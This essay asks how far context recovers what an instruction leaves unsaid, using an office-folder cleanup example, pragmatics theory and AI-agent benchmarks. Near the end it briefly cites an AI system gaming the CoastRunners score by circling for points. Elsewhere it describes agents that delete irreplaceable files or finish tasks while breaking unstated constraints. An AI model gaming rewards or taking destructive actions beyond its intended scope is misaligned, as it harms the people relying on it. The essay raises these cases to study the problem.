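# How much of a task's intended meaning can be recovered from its local context

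## What an instruction leaves unsaid

People who assign a task seldom state everything they want. They leave out what seems obvious, what they forgot and what they have not yet thought about, and whoever does the work has to fill the gaps. Linguists, software engineers, lawyers and, more recently, AI researchers have studied how well the gaps are filled. The intended meaning of an instruction is what the person giving it wants done, including conditions they would insist on but did not state.

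Suppose an office manager sends an assistant the message "Clean up the reports folder before the audit." The assistant may be a person or an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as files, search or email. The shared drive has two folders with "reports" in the name. One holds quarterly accounts that were changed last Tuesday, and the other holds trip reports that nobody has opened for four years. The assistant can tell which folder she means from the file names and dates alone.

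No note on the drive forbids the assistant to delete the ledgers. Someone who had never set foot in the office would still know not to destroy records an auditor needs, and the manager would be surprised to learn that she had to write it down. It is harder to know what to do with old drafts, because some managers want a folder of final versions only, while others keep every draft to show how a figure changed. Unless the manager has mentioned her preference somewhere, the assistant can learn it only by asking her a clarifying question about what she meant.

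Missing meaning is recoverable when a competent reader can infer it correctly without asking. Such a reader can infer the choice of folder from the drive and the rule about audit records from general knowledge, but can't infer from either what should happen to the drafts.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

"Clean up" is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more distinct readings. The manager may want the assistant to sort and rename the files, or to delete the surplus.

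If she had written "delete the old drafts", the verb would be clear, but "old" would be vague because it has no sharp boundary. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes such words as having an open threshold. "Tall" means taller than some height that nobody has fixed, and who counts as "old" depends on whether a 16-year-old or a 50-year-old is judging. The possible readings of a vague word are close together (taller than 185 cm, taller than 186 cm), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Égré still counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word can be made precise in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes the two, giving "bald" as an example of a word that seems vague but not ambiguous. For the assistant, the distance between the readings probably matters more than whether vagueness counts as ambiguity. Setting the cut-off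 for "old" at eleven months instead of twelve puts a handful of files at risk, while deleting when she meant sorting could empty the folder.

An instruction is underspecified when it omits something needed to do the task as intended. The manager's message, for example, doesn't mention drafts or backups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he is going to visit "one of my sisters". The meaning is plain, but the listener still doesn't know where he is going. "I ordered filet mignon" likewise leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked, as it should in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. In everyday speech, this is often called ambiguity too. A strict philosopher of language would deny that even "the reports folder" is ambiguous, since the phrase has one meaning that fits two folders. The strict sense is useful for studying words,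 but the looser sense, in which an instruction is ambiguous if it has distinct readings as a whole, is more useful here because the assistant could do two different things in either case.

The categories also overlap. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) treats underspecification as the broader category, because every ambiguous sentence leaves something for non-linguistic information to fill in. Researchers who test AI agents tend to prefer a sharper distinction. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) define an ambiguous request as one with several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, and an underspecified request as one that lacks information needed to solve the task. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a grid that sorts cases by whether information is ambiguous or missing and by which part of the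 task it concerns: the goal, the context (which files, which tools) or the constraints on what the agent may do. Their grid applies to the folder as follows.

| Part of the task | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clean up" may mean sort or delete | No description of the finished folder |
| Context | Two folders have "reports" in the name | No mention of any folder |
| Constraint | "Keep what matters" may or may not cover drafts | No mention of what must stay |

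Her actual message has an ambiguous goal and a missing constraint, and the missing constraint is easier to overlook because the sentence reads as complete without it. Pu and colleagues encountered this problem when they deleted phrases from task descriptions. Removing the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users, which is a valid task but not the intended one.

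Readers can overlook ambiguity as well. Sperber and Wilson (1996) observe in *Relevance* that hearers usually pick one reading without realising they have made a choice. Such unconscious disambiguation occurs when hearers told that "Jones has bought the Times" think of a copy of the newspaper and never consider the company that publishes it. An assistant whose last employer always meant "delete" by "clean up" may likewise take a new employer to mean "delete" without noticing that the phrase has other readings.

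### Local context and where it ends

Local context consists of facts particular to this occasion. The nearest source is the wording of the instruction, where "before the audit" sets a deadline and hints at a purpose. The next is the conversation. If the manager complained last week that the drive was full, she is more likely to want files deleted, whereas a complaint that she could never find anything makes sorting more likely. The workspace provides further evidence, such as file dates, a subfolder called "archive" and whether last night's backup ran or failed. Facts about the person and her role are the broadest source. She may, for instance, head the finance team and have to answer the auditors' questions herself.

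Philosophers have made similar distinctions, but with different boundaries. Mazzarella, Negro and Penco (2022), in *Contexts*, separate linguistic context, the text before and after a phrase, from extralinguistic context, the physical and cognitive features of the situation. They also describe Saul Kripke's distinction between active or "local" context, which contains the questions, topics and assertions of one conversation, and passive or "global" context, which contains the general background information available to the speakers. Kripke's local context is narrower than the rings, which also include the files and the person.

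Convention, a default settled by a trade, role or community, lies beyond the rings. A bookkeeper may take for granted, without opening the drive, that working papers stay on file for a fixed number of years. General values are wider still. They are the knowledge, which holds across occasions, of what people want, forbid and take for granted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science supports the boundary between the rings and convention in its entry on common ground, which is roughly what a set of people believe they share. Personal common ground comes from joint experience and concerns particular people, places and times. Communal common ground is generic. For example, two pediatricians who have just met can each assume that the other knows pediatric practice. But the entry's communities range from dentists to all speakers of English, so it isn't obvious where convention stops and general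 values begin.

As a rough test, a fact is local if it would not hold had a different manager at a different firm sent the same message. Last night's failed backup is local by this test, but the norm against destroying audit records is not. A retention policy saved in the folder is harder to classify because it is a convention that the assistant learns from the workspace. It seems fairest to treat the file as local evidence of a convention.

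Many linguists would reject this boundary. Sperber and Wilson define context as a subset of the hearer's assumptions about the world, including scientific hypotheses, religious beliefs and general cultural assumptions as well as what the speaker has just said. By their definition, the norm about audit records is also context. In *Context in Communication*, Airenti, Cruciani and Plebe (2017) use the term for anything from the preceding words to general shared knowledge and social roles, and call the concept controversial. Mazzarella and colleagues report that philosophers don't agree on which notion of context suits which purpose.

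If context includes everything a reader knows, it has settled the meaning every time a reader succeeds without asking, and the claim that context usually settles meaning risks becoming empty. If context is defined narrowly, a researcher can hide the conversation or the files and see what the reader still gets right.

### Two measures of recoverability

One measure is P(*m* | *w*, *c*), the probability a reader assigns to the speaker's intended meaning *m* given the words *w* and the local context *c*. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, start from the idea that every request has a distribution over the things its author might have meant. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but usually doesn't. "Who won the US Open?" could plausibly refer to either the men's or the women's singles.

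Suppose the assistant, going by the words alone, gives "sort" and "delete" a probability of 0.5 each, then finds the manager's complaint about the full drive and raises "delete" to 0.9. If she meant deletion, the context has made her meaning nearly recoverable. If she meant sorting, the complaint has lowered the probability of the correct reading from 0.5 to 0.1 and made the assistant confidently wrong. A reader's confidence therefore can't measure how much meaning was recovered until someone establishes what the speaker meant. Zhang and Choi regard collecting the true distribution of interpretations as intractable because it shifts with time, place and individual preference, so they use sampled interpretations instead.

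The other measure is whether the finished work satisfies the person who asked for it. An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct reading, which is to delete superseded files from the accounts folder, and deletes them. One of those files was the only record of why the third-quarter revenue figure changed. The manager had assumed that nobody would delete such a record, and she is furious. Now suppose she wanted the files deleted, but the assistant wrongly concluded that she wanted them sorted and moved the old ones into a subfolder. The auditors found what they needed, and she was content.

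In principle, the condition about the revenue record was part of her intended meaning, so 0.95 was never the right number. But a researcher computes the probability over readings that somebody has listed, which leaves out any condition nobody thought of. Measuring satisfaction with the result catches some of those omissions, but also rewards lucky guesses.

Pu and colleagues first use a language model to score every piece of a task description for "guessability", an estimate of whether an agent could infer that piece from context. They then delete pieces and run agents several times on what is left. They class a gap as benign if the agents reach the same successful end state every time, divergent if some runs succeed and the end states vary, and outcome-critical if every run fails. They base the final classification on the runs, which seems right because agents can search for missing information.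 For example, an agent that lacks a file name can list the contents of the folder.

### How researchers test AI agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a pass rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that meet the rule. Rules differ in strictness. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests requirements that users expect but never state, and it counts a scenario as passed only if the agent meets every criterion, typically three to five. One of its requests, similar to the folder example, is "Delete old documents to free up space." The request implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups, so an agent that removes the largest old files may destroy irreplaceable work. The benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so its pass rates help to compare models but are a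 poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary offices.

The figure depends on how repeated attempts are counted. An agent that succeeds once in three tries at every task averages 33%, and so does an agent that succeeds every time at a third of the tasks and never at the rest. If one success in three tries is enough, a score known as pass@3, the first agent gets 100% and the second 33%. If all three tries must succeed, the first gets 0% and the second still gets 33%. The stricter count is the right one for work that nobody can undo, such as deleting files without a backup.

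Huang and colleagues score completion (whether the agent produced the required result) separately from compliance (whether it respected the constraints), and success requires both. With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%. When the researchers removed the constraints from the instructions but still scored against them, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs and succeeded in none. Completing a task is therefore weak evidence that the person got what they wanted. The zero success rate should be interpreted with caution, though, because the scoring does not distinguish constraints that any careful reader would have guessed from those that nobody could have.

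To test whether agents ask good questions, researchers often use a simulated user, a second language model that stands in for the person. Pu and colleagues give their simulated user the original task and the facts that were deleted from it. It answers questions about those facts and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. This method is cheap and repeatable, but it guarantees that the crucial question has an answer. A real manager may not have thought about the question until somebody asked.

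### Three views

People disagree about how to fill the gaps in an instruction, though nobody holds that one source is always enough. Some think the situation settles most instructions, so a reader who looks closely at the conversation, the files and the person will seldom need much else. Others think filling the gaps takes general values, because the most important conditions are often ones nobody thinks to write down. Still others think the reader should ask the speaker whenever the value of information (how much knowing the answer would improve the expected result) outweighs the trouble of asking.

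## The case that the situation settles most instructions

The best arguments for trusting the situation come from pragmatics, the study of how hearers work out what a speaker means from the words used. Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" normally closes it instead of answering yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives this as an example of an inference people make constantly and mostly without noticing. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) describes a dinner guest who says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The words fit both dishes, but the listener picks up the nearer one, because the guest would hardly ask for a dish they already had beside them.

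### Grice's maxims, applied to one request

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained such inferences by supposing that people in conversation cooperate. His cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He grouped the maxims under this principle into Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, which includes being brief and avoiding ambiguity (Manner). Grice saw talk as one kind of purposive behaviour and drew parallels with shared work. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth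 might be welcome later.

Grice's maxims help to interpret the office manager's message, "Clean up the reports folder before the audit". She wrote only "the reports folder", so by Quantity she must think that is enough for the assistant to find it. If she had meant the trip reports that nobody has opened for four years, she would have needed to say so. By Relation, "before the audit" has to be relevant to the job, which points to the quarterly accounts and suggests that the auditors will look inside the folder. By Manner, a clear speaker who wanted the files gone would probably have written "delete", which is shorter and much plainer than "clean up", so her choice is mild evidence that she wants them sorted. Quality fits badly, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Grice conceded that he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that they needed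 widening to cover directing what others do.

Grice also wrote out the steps by which a hearer reaches an unstated conclusion, which he called a conversational implicature. For the manager's message, the steps are roughly these. She has said that she wants the folder cleaned up before the audit. The assistant has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, and mentioning the audit would be cooperative only if she thought the auditors would open the folder. She knows the assistant can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so she means the assistant to conclude that the auditors will open the folder. She can cancel the implicature by adding "though they won't look in there", and the assistant then has to find some other reason for the deadline.

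Omissions can be informative too. In one of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than he needs, so he concludes that the other person doesn't know the town. An assistant could similarly conclude that a manager who doesn't mention drafts has no firm view about them. That inference seems riskier to me than the one in Grice's example, because people also leave out what they think is obvious.

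Grice wrote that to work out what a speaker implies, a hearer needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, other background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of these and know that they do. Because he lists background knowledge separately from context, an inference that seems to come from context may depend as much on knowing what auditors do as on anything on the drive.

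### Relevance theory and the words as evidence

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, kept Grice's idea that hearers infer intentions but replaced his maxims with a single trade-off. A remark is more relevant to someone the more worthwhile conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes to process. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask about dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat" because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46", which leads to the same conclusions but requires arithmetic to reach them.

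A speaker, just by speaking, invites the hearer to presume that the remark is worth the effort and is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to make. From this Wilson and Sperber derive a procedure in which the hearer tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. The hearer can stop there because a speaker who wants to be understood will choose words whose first satisfactory reading is the intended one, so looking for a second would normally waste effort.

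Wilson and Sperber admit that the resulting hypothesis "may well be false" but hold that it is still the best a rational hearer can do. The procedure works only as well as the speaker's guess about what will come to the hearer's mind first. A manager who has spent the morning with the auditors may not realize that an assistant who has spent it on disk-space warnings will think first of deletion.

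Carston, in *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, applies the theory to what people say outright as well as what they hint. She imagines coming into the kitchen at breakfast, seeing her companion search the bottom of a cupboard, and saying "On the top shelf." He understands that the marmalade is on the top shelf, though she never mentioned marmalade. Listeners also fill in details missing from complete sentences, usually taking "I've had a shower" to mean today and "It's snowing" to mean here.

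In Carston's longest example, Ann suggests tennis and Bob replies, "It's raining." Ann expects his reply to amount to a yes or a no. She knows that people are unlikely to play tennis where it is raining, and that rain would answer her suggestion only if it were falling where they are. She therefore takes Bob to mean that it is raining there, and concludes that they won't play. Carston thinks Ann adjusts her guess about what Bob stated alongside her guess about what he implied until the two fit, rather than going through these steps in sequence.

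Hodgson (2018), in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*, describes Carston's thesis that linguistic meaning underdetermines what is said. In Carston's example, a diner who says "This steak is raw" may mean that the steak is undercooked. Some semanticists reply that whatever context adds to the stated content fills an unpronounced slot already present in the grammar. The dispute makes little difference to someone carrying out an instruction, who has to get the missing piece from the context on either account.

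Carston also observes that speakers often leave unspoken what is already active in the hearer's mind, as the marmalade was. If that holds for instructions, people would mostly omit what the reader can supply, so even a message that leaves out a lot could be easy to follow.

### Why an efficient language is ambiguous

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, give a mathematical reason to expect such omissions. They argue that any efficient system of communication will look ambiguous out of context, provided context is informative about meaning. They were responding to Noam Chomsky, who had cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

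They measure a hearer's uncertainty by its entropy, in bits. If *M* is the set of possible meanings, then

H[*M*] = −Σ P(*m*) log₂ P(*m*)

Two equally likely meanings give one bit. Once the hearer knows the context, the probabilities change, and the uncertainty that remains on average over contexts is

H[*M* | *C*] = −Σ P(*c*) Σ P(*m* | *c*) log₂ P(*m* | *c*)

When context carries information about meaning, a hearer needs less information from the words to identify what is meant than they would without it. An efficient language supplies only what the hearer can't get from context, so its words don't determine a meaning in isolation.

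Suppose the manager writes "clean up" equally often to mean organising files and deleting them. The disk is full half the time. When it is full, she means deleting nine times in ten, and when it isn't, she means organising nine times in ten. The assistant has one bit of uncertainty about her meaning before checking the disk and about 0.47 bits after. Checking the disk therefore provides more than half the information that an unambiguous verb would.

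Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that ambiguity saves effort. If two meanings seldom turn up in the same situations, a language can use the easier word for both. The NATO alphabet does the opposite, and pilots say the longer "Bravo" for B because the channel is noisy. Piantadosi and colleagues predicted that easier forms would have more meanings, and tested this on 65,417 English word forms and several hundred thousand German and Dutch ones. In all three languages, shorter and more frequent forms had more meanings. The results for syllables were less consistent, and for German syllables the effect of length was the opposite of what they predicted.

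These counts show that languages reuse easy words, but they don't show that hearers recover what speakers mean. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) comes closer. It compares how ambiguous a word is, measured as the entropy of its meanings, with how much its usual contexts reveal about it. In all 18 languages studied, more ambiguous words tended to occur in more informative contexts. The ambiguity measure, which came from the language model BERT, is rough. For English, its correlation with a count from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, was only 0.40.

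Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, objects that Piantadosi and colleagues misunderstood Chomsky, who studies language as a biological capacity for structured computation. Even if Svenonius is right, the result about efficient codes still holds, since it doesn't depend on what language evolved for. A more serious limitation here is that Piantadosi and colleagues include world knowledge in *C*, along with the conversation and the surroundings. The inequality would therefore hold even if only general knowledge, and nothing in the local situation, helped identify the meaning.

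Piantadosi and colleagues also have to assume that miscommunication is rare enough to ignore as an approximation, and they quote the linguist Stephen Levinson's maxim that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". Their evidence includes an experiment by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers, in which people said "small bat" when a larger bat was also present, but much less often said "baseball bat" when the other bat was an animal. Piantadosi and colleagues infer that context usually resolves the second kind of ambiguity, so speakers don't need to avoid it. But the speakers may never have noticed the other meaning, which would fit with what psychologists have found about speakers' overconfidence. The true rate of misunderstanding is also unknown. Piantadosi and colleagues mention a collection of real cases, but its compilers had no way to estimate how often misunderstandings happen. Conversation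 is also forgiving, because people can repair a misunderstanding in the next sentence, while an assistant who empties a folder overnight has no such chance.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, turned Gricean reasoning into a calculation, which researchers now call the Rational Speech Acts model. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes it as a recursion with three layers of inference. At the bottom is a literal listener, who spreads belief evenly over every meaning a word fits. If |*w*| is the number of meanings that word *w* fits, then

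L₀(*m* | *w*) = 1/|*w*| if *w* fits *m*, and 0 otherwise

Next comes a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, preferring those that are informative and cheap to produce:

S(*w* | *m*) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(*m* | *w*) − D(*w*)])

Here D(*w*) is the cost of the word and α is the speaker's rationality, meaning how reliably the speaker picks the better word. The pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice, and weighs it by how likely each meaning was in this context before anyone spoke:

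L₁(*m* | *w*, *c*) = S(*w* | *m*) P(*m* | *c*) / Σ S(*w* | *m*′) P(*m*′ | *c*)

In this example, "clean up" fits both organising and deleting, "delete" fits only deleting, and the two take the same effort to say. With α = 1, the speaker chooses among the fitting words in proportion to 1/|*w*|, where |*w*| is the number of meanings a word fits.

| What the manager wants | Chance she writes "clean up" | Chance she writes "delete" |
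|---|---|---|
| Organising | 1 | 0 |
| Deleting | 1/3 | 2/3 |

"Clean up" is therefore three times as likely from a manager who wants organising as from one who wants deleting. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the pragmatic listener assigns organising a probability of 0.75. This quantifies the argument from Manner that she could have written "delete" but didn't.

Now the assistant notices that the disk is full, and lowers the prior probability of organising to 0.2. The prior odds of organising are then one to four, and the wording multiplies them by three, giving three to four, or a probability of about 0.43. The full disk has reversed the preferred reading and raised the assistant's uncertainty from 0.81 bits to about 0.99. This is consistent with the inequality of Piantadosi and colleagues, which holds on average over contexts, so a particular fact can still make a reader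 less sure.

The answer also depends on how carefully the manager chooses her words. At α = 2, a manager who wants deletion writes "clean up" only one time in five, so the probability that "clean up" means organising rises to 0.56 despite the full disk. A literal listener, who ignores what else she might have written, would leave that probability at 0.2.

A defender of context can fairly reply that a situation usually contains more than one cue. If the assistant finds another cue as strong as the full disk and independent of it, the probability of organising falls to 0.16 and the uncertainty to 0.63 bits. But independent cues are hard to find. For example, a full disk and the manager's complaint about it are largely the same piece of evidence.

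Whether people reason like this is less certain than the first results suggested. Frank and Goodman showed 745 people sets of three objects and had different groups bet on which word a speaker would use, which object was most salient, and which object a speaker meant by a given word. The model's predictions for listeners correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99. But Sikos and colleagues point out that the word fitted only one object in about a third of the items, and that no reasoning could resolve the ambiguity in about 40%. Pragmatic reasoning could single out one object in only about 17%. In their further experiments, a model of a literal listener who combined word meaning with salience predicted the responses as well as the full model did.

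They also report figures from an earlier replication that used a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "blue", and one who meant the square could have said "square", so both "green" and "circle" should point to the green circle. When the word was "green", 64% of listeners' responses went to the green circle, but when it was "circle", 65% went to the blue circle, which was the most salient object to begin with.

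The results suggest that readers rely more on what stands out than on what the speaker might have said instead, though these were single trials with strangers on a web page, and colleagues may well do better. In the folder example, such readers would put the probability that the manager meant organising near 0.2 after seeing the full disk. They would then delete with some confidence, even if she had chosen "clean up" with care.

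### What the state of a room reveals

Besides helping to interpret words, the situation can be evidence of what people want when they have said nothing about it. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed this idea for robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and nobody has told it to avoid breaking the vase. But people have been walking around that room, and they would probably have broken a vase in their path by now if they hadn't taken care to go around it. The vase is still intact, which is evidence that they value it.

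The robot works backwards from the room as it now stands. For each set of preferences a person might have, it adds up the probabilities of the histories that could have led to that state. The robot then gives more weight to preferences that make the observed room more likely. The original tests used small grid worlds where the robot knew how its surroundings behaved. In 2021, David Lindner, Shah and colleagues used learned models to extend the method to simulated robots, which could reproduce some skills from a single snapshot of a body performing them.

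The state of a workspace is stronger evidence of what someone wants when it would be unlikely to look that way if nobody cared. Old drafts on a manager's drive are weak evidence that she wants them, since drafts accumulate without anyone deciding to keep them. If 95% of managers who value old drafts still have them, and 80% of managers who don't value them also have them, then finding drafts barely changes the odds that this manager values hers. A subfolder of dated drafts, each labelled with the figure it changed, is much stronger evidence because somebody had to create it deliberately.

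A request to clean up makes the manager's wishes harder to infer from the current layout, because she is asking for that layout to be changed. The assistant can't assume she endorses all of it. The layout also developed during ordinary weeks, so it may not reflect what she wants for an audit.

### Context as evidence of intention

The philosopher Kent Bach has argued against saying that context determines what a speaker means, though he accepts that understanding takes more than decoding and remarks in *Conversational Impliciture* that no one seriously believes otherwise. Two managers could have identical drives, equally full disks and the same message to send, yet one might want the files sorted and the other might want them deleted. Since their situations are the same, the difference in meaning has to come from what each of them intends. Context still limits what a speaker can reasonably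 expect a hearer to understand, and it gives the hearer evidence of what the speaker means.

Most of the theorists in this section can accept the point. Wilson and Sperber describe comprehension as inference that may go wrong, and the Rational Speech Acts model returns probabilities. For practical purposes, the evidence only needs to be good most of the time. Saying that the situation settles an instruction then has to mean that one reading is probable enough to act on, and how probable it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

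Grice's account offers a further reply, because on his definition a speaker implicates something only if she thinks the hearer can work it out. A manager who knows that her assistant can't tell whether she means sorting or deleting can't reasonably send two words and expect the right result. Speakers who think about their hearers will tend to mean what their hearers can infer from the evidence, and to add words when the evidence would mislead. But this depends on their knowing what evidence the hearer has.

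### When speaker and hearer see different things

On 25 October 1854, at Balaclava in the Crimea, Lord Raglan was commanding the British army from high ground and could see Russian troops preparing to remove British guns from redoubts they had captured that morning. He ordered the cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander, was in the valley below, where the ground hid the redoubts. The guns he knew about belonged to a Russian battery at the far end of the valley. He asked Captain Nolan, who had brought the order, which guns Raglan meant, and Nolan answered with a gesture that seemed to point down the valley. About 670 men of the Light Brigade charged the battery, and more than a hundred died.

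Raglan's order at Balaclava to stop the enemy carrying away the guns was hardly ambiguous from his position, because he could see only one set of guns being carried away. Its brevity was consistent with Grice's maxims. Lucan's situation also supplied a referent, but it was a different set of guns from the one Raglan meant.

The usual reply is that the relevant context is the two men's common ground, not what either could see. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines common ground, roughly, as what the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people judge what belongs in it. Raglan could see the captured guns, but they were not common ground, so he should not have relied on them. On this view, the charge resulted from a speaker neglecting common ground, so it isn't evidence against readers who use it.

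The reply is correct but incomplete, and the other arguments already depend on speaker and hearer sharing the relevant knowledge. Grice required that both have the relevant information and know that they do. Piantadosi and colleagues assume that both have similar models of the world and the same ability to use context. Frank and Goodman's prior represents knowledge that speaker and hearer share. But people don't experience their own context as private, and each party has to guess what the other knows. The arguments from pragmatics are therefore strongest for people who work side by side, and weaker for a message sent to somebody in another room.

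Lucan did have one warning, because the order referred to guns that the enemy was carrying away and the battery in front of him was not moving. When nothing the listener can see quite fits the description, the speaker may be looking at something else.

The same care applies to the folder. The manager's complaint last week is common ground because she made it to the assistant, but the assistant shouldn't assume she had a note in a forgotten subfolder in mind when she wrote. The note may still affect what she would insist on, as last night's failed backup does. She hasn't heard about the failure, so she can't have had it in mind either. But an assistant who ignored it for that reason could read her message correctly, delete the files she wanted deleted, and destroy the only copies.

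## The case that filling the gaps takes general values

A log on the drive may record that last night's backup failed, but nothing on the drive explains why that is a reason not to delete files. To understand that, an assistant has to know that people hate losing the only copy of their accounts. Those who would fill gaps from general values argue that every request has indefinitely many unstated conditions, that the situation reveals only a few of them, and that the rest come from what people care about in general.

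### Conditions without end

In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), the jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". The servant has to understand that the money is for the meat and that he should go as soon as his other work allows. He should buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup, get the best he can at a fair price, and go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat, bring it home for the family, and return the change. Lieber wrote that if the housekeeper had listed all eight conditions, the list would have needed further specifications, and he asked, "Where would be the end?" Judges still quote the passage, as Richard Posner did in a 2013 opinion.

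Lieber was complaining about English statutes, whose drafters piled up specifications hoping to leave nothing to interpretation. A note in the 1880 edition describes what happened after a boiler explosion killed a fireman on the Thames steamboat *Victoria* in 1838. The coroner's jury recorded the ten gallons of scalding water, the half bushel of burning cinders and the fact that the man "instantly died". A court still found the record defective, because the jury had dated the man's presence on board but not the explosion, and the judges thought "instantly" could mean the next day.

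Only two of the servant's eight conditions, the kind of meat and the choice of butcher, depend on the particular household. Four are customs of trade and domestic service, such as returning the change. The remaining two, not tampering with the meat and not stealing it, would hold almost anywhere, and breaking them would be worse than buying the wrong cut. Lieber didn't sort the conditions this way, and one invented errand can't show how requests divide in general. Still, a reader who knew only the household would plausibly miss most of what the housekeeper wanted.

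The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about requests that seem complete. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, quotes his example of a restaurant customer who says "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." The customer assumes that the meal won't be delivered to his house and that the steak won't be encased in concrete or stuffed into his pockets. Searle also compared cutting grass with cutting a cake. He thought "cut" isn't ambiguous, yet someone who stabs the lawn with a knife or runs a lawnmower over the cake has failed to obey. What counts as obeying depends on background assumptions. In a business that sells strips of lawn to customers in a hurry, a knife might be the right tool for cutting grass.

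As Recanati points out, Searle held in 1969 that speakers can say whatever they can mean. Taken literally, that principle conflicts with his later examples, because any words added to exclude the concrete would bring in new assumptions. The examples are compatible with a weaker principle, that a speaker can always state what she has implied, though the new sentence will have unstated assumptions too. The customer can therefore rule out any particular misunderstanding but not all of them.

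Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calls what a hearer brings to such requests the Background. He describes it as a set of capacities rather than rules, because applying any rule takes further capacities. He also distinguishes a "deep Background" common to all human beings from local practices. A reader of Proust may be puzzled by the customs at an aristocratic dinner party, but can safely assume that the guests didn't stuff the food in their ears. Searle also denies that normal understanding involves a separate act of interpretation. The waiter doesn't consider concrete and reject it, just as someone who looks at a tree doesn't have to infer that it has a back.

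Much of Searle's Background has little to do with values. His examples include knowing how to walk and knowing that an axe made of butter won't chop wood. A waiter could serve steak correctly for years by copying other waiters, without knowing why a customer would object to concrete. The examples therefore show that a reader needs a lot of general knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that the reader must know what people care about. That knowledge becomes necessary when there is nothing to copy, such as when the kitchen runs out of steak and the waiter has to decide whether the customer would accept lamb.

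### From some values to all of morality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a much larger conclusion in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies his mother with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

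He could add a condition against explosions, but then his mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each added condition still allows other disasters, which the owner doesn't foresee because no rescuer would consider such plans. He also cares about much more than distance: he wants his mother alive, unburned and not traumatised, and he would rather the family dog survived too, but not if that meant her death. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

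Some arithmetic shows where the danger comes from. If an outcome would ordinarily have probability *p*, and the device resets time after it with probability *r*, then

final probability ∝ *p*(1 − *r*)

Suppose that by chance alone, a firefighter would carry the mother out one time in ten and an explosion would throw her clear one time in a million. If the device always accepts both outcomes, the firefighter is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. Now suppose it puts so much weight on distance that it accepts every explosion but only one rescue in ten million. The explosion becomes a hundred times as likely as the firefighter. The owner has left out the same values in both cases, but the omission does harm only when the search is strong enough to reach outcomes that would otherwise almost never happen.

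An office assistant, by comparison, considers only a narrow range of actions. People asked to clear a folder choose among the things office workers ordinarily do, and a language model trained on human writing has absorbed many of the same habits. Training that rewards only a measured result can weaken the protection these habits give against unintended actions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

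Yudkowsky argues that the reader needs a whole morality because nobody can predict which values a plan will affect. This is a good reason to want a reader with broad knowledge, but it doesn't follow that every task requires all of that knowledge. The assistant can do less damage if the manager lets it move files but not delete them. It can also stop when a plan looks strange, which takes less knowledge than ranking every possible outcome. Yudkowsky asks whether saving the mother would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. Firefighters can carry her down the stairs together without answering that question, even if they would disagree about it.

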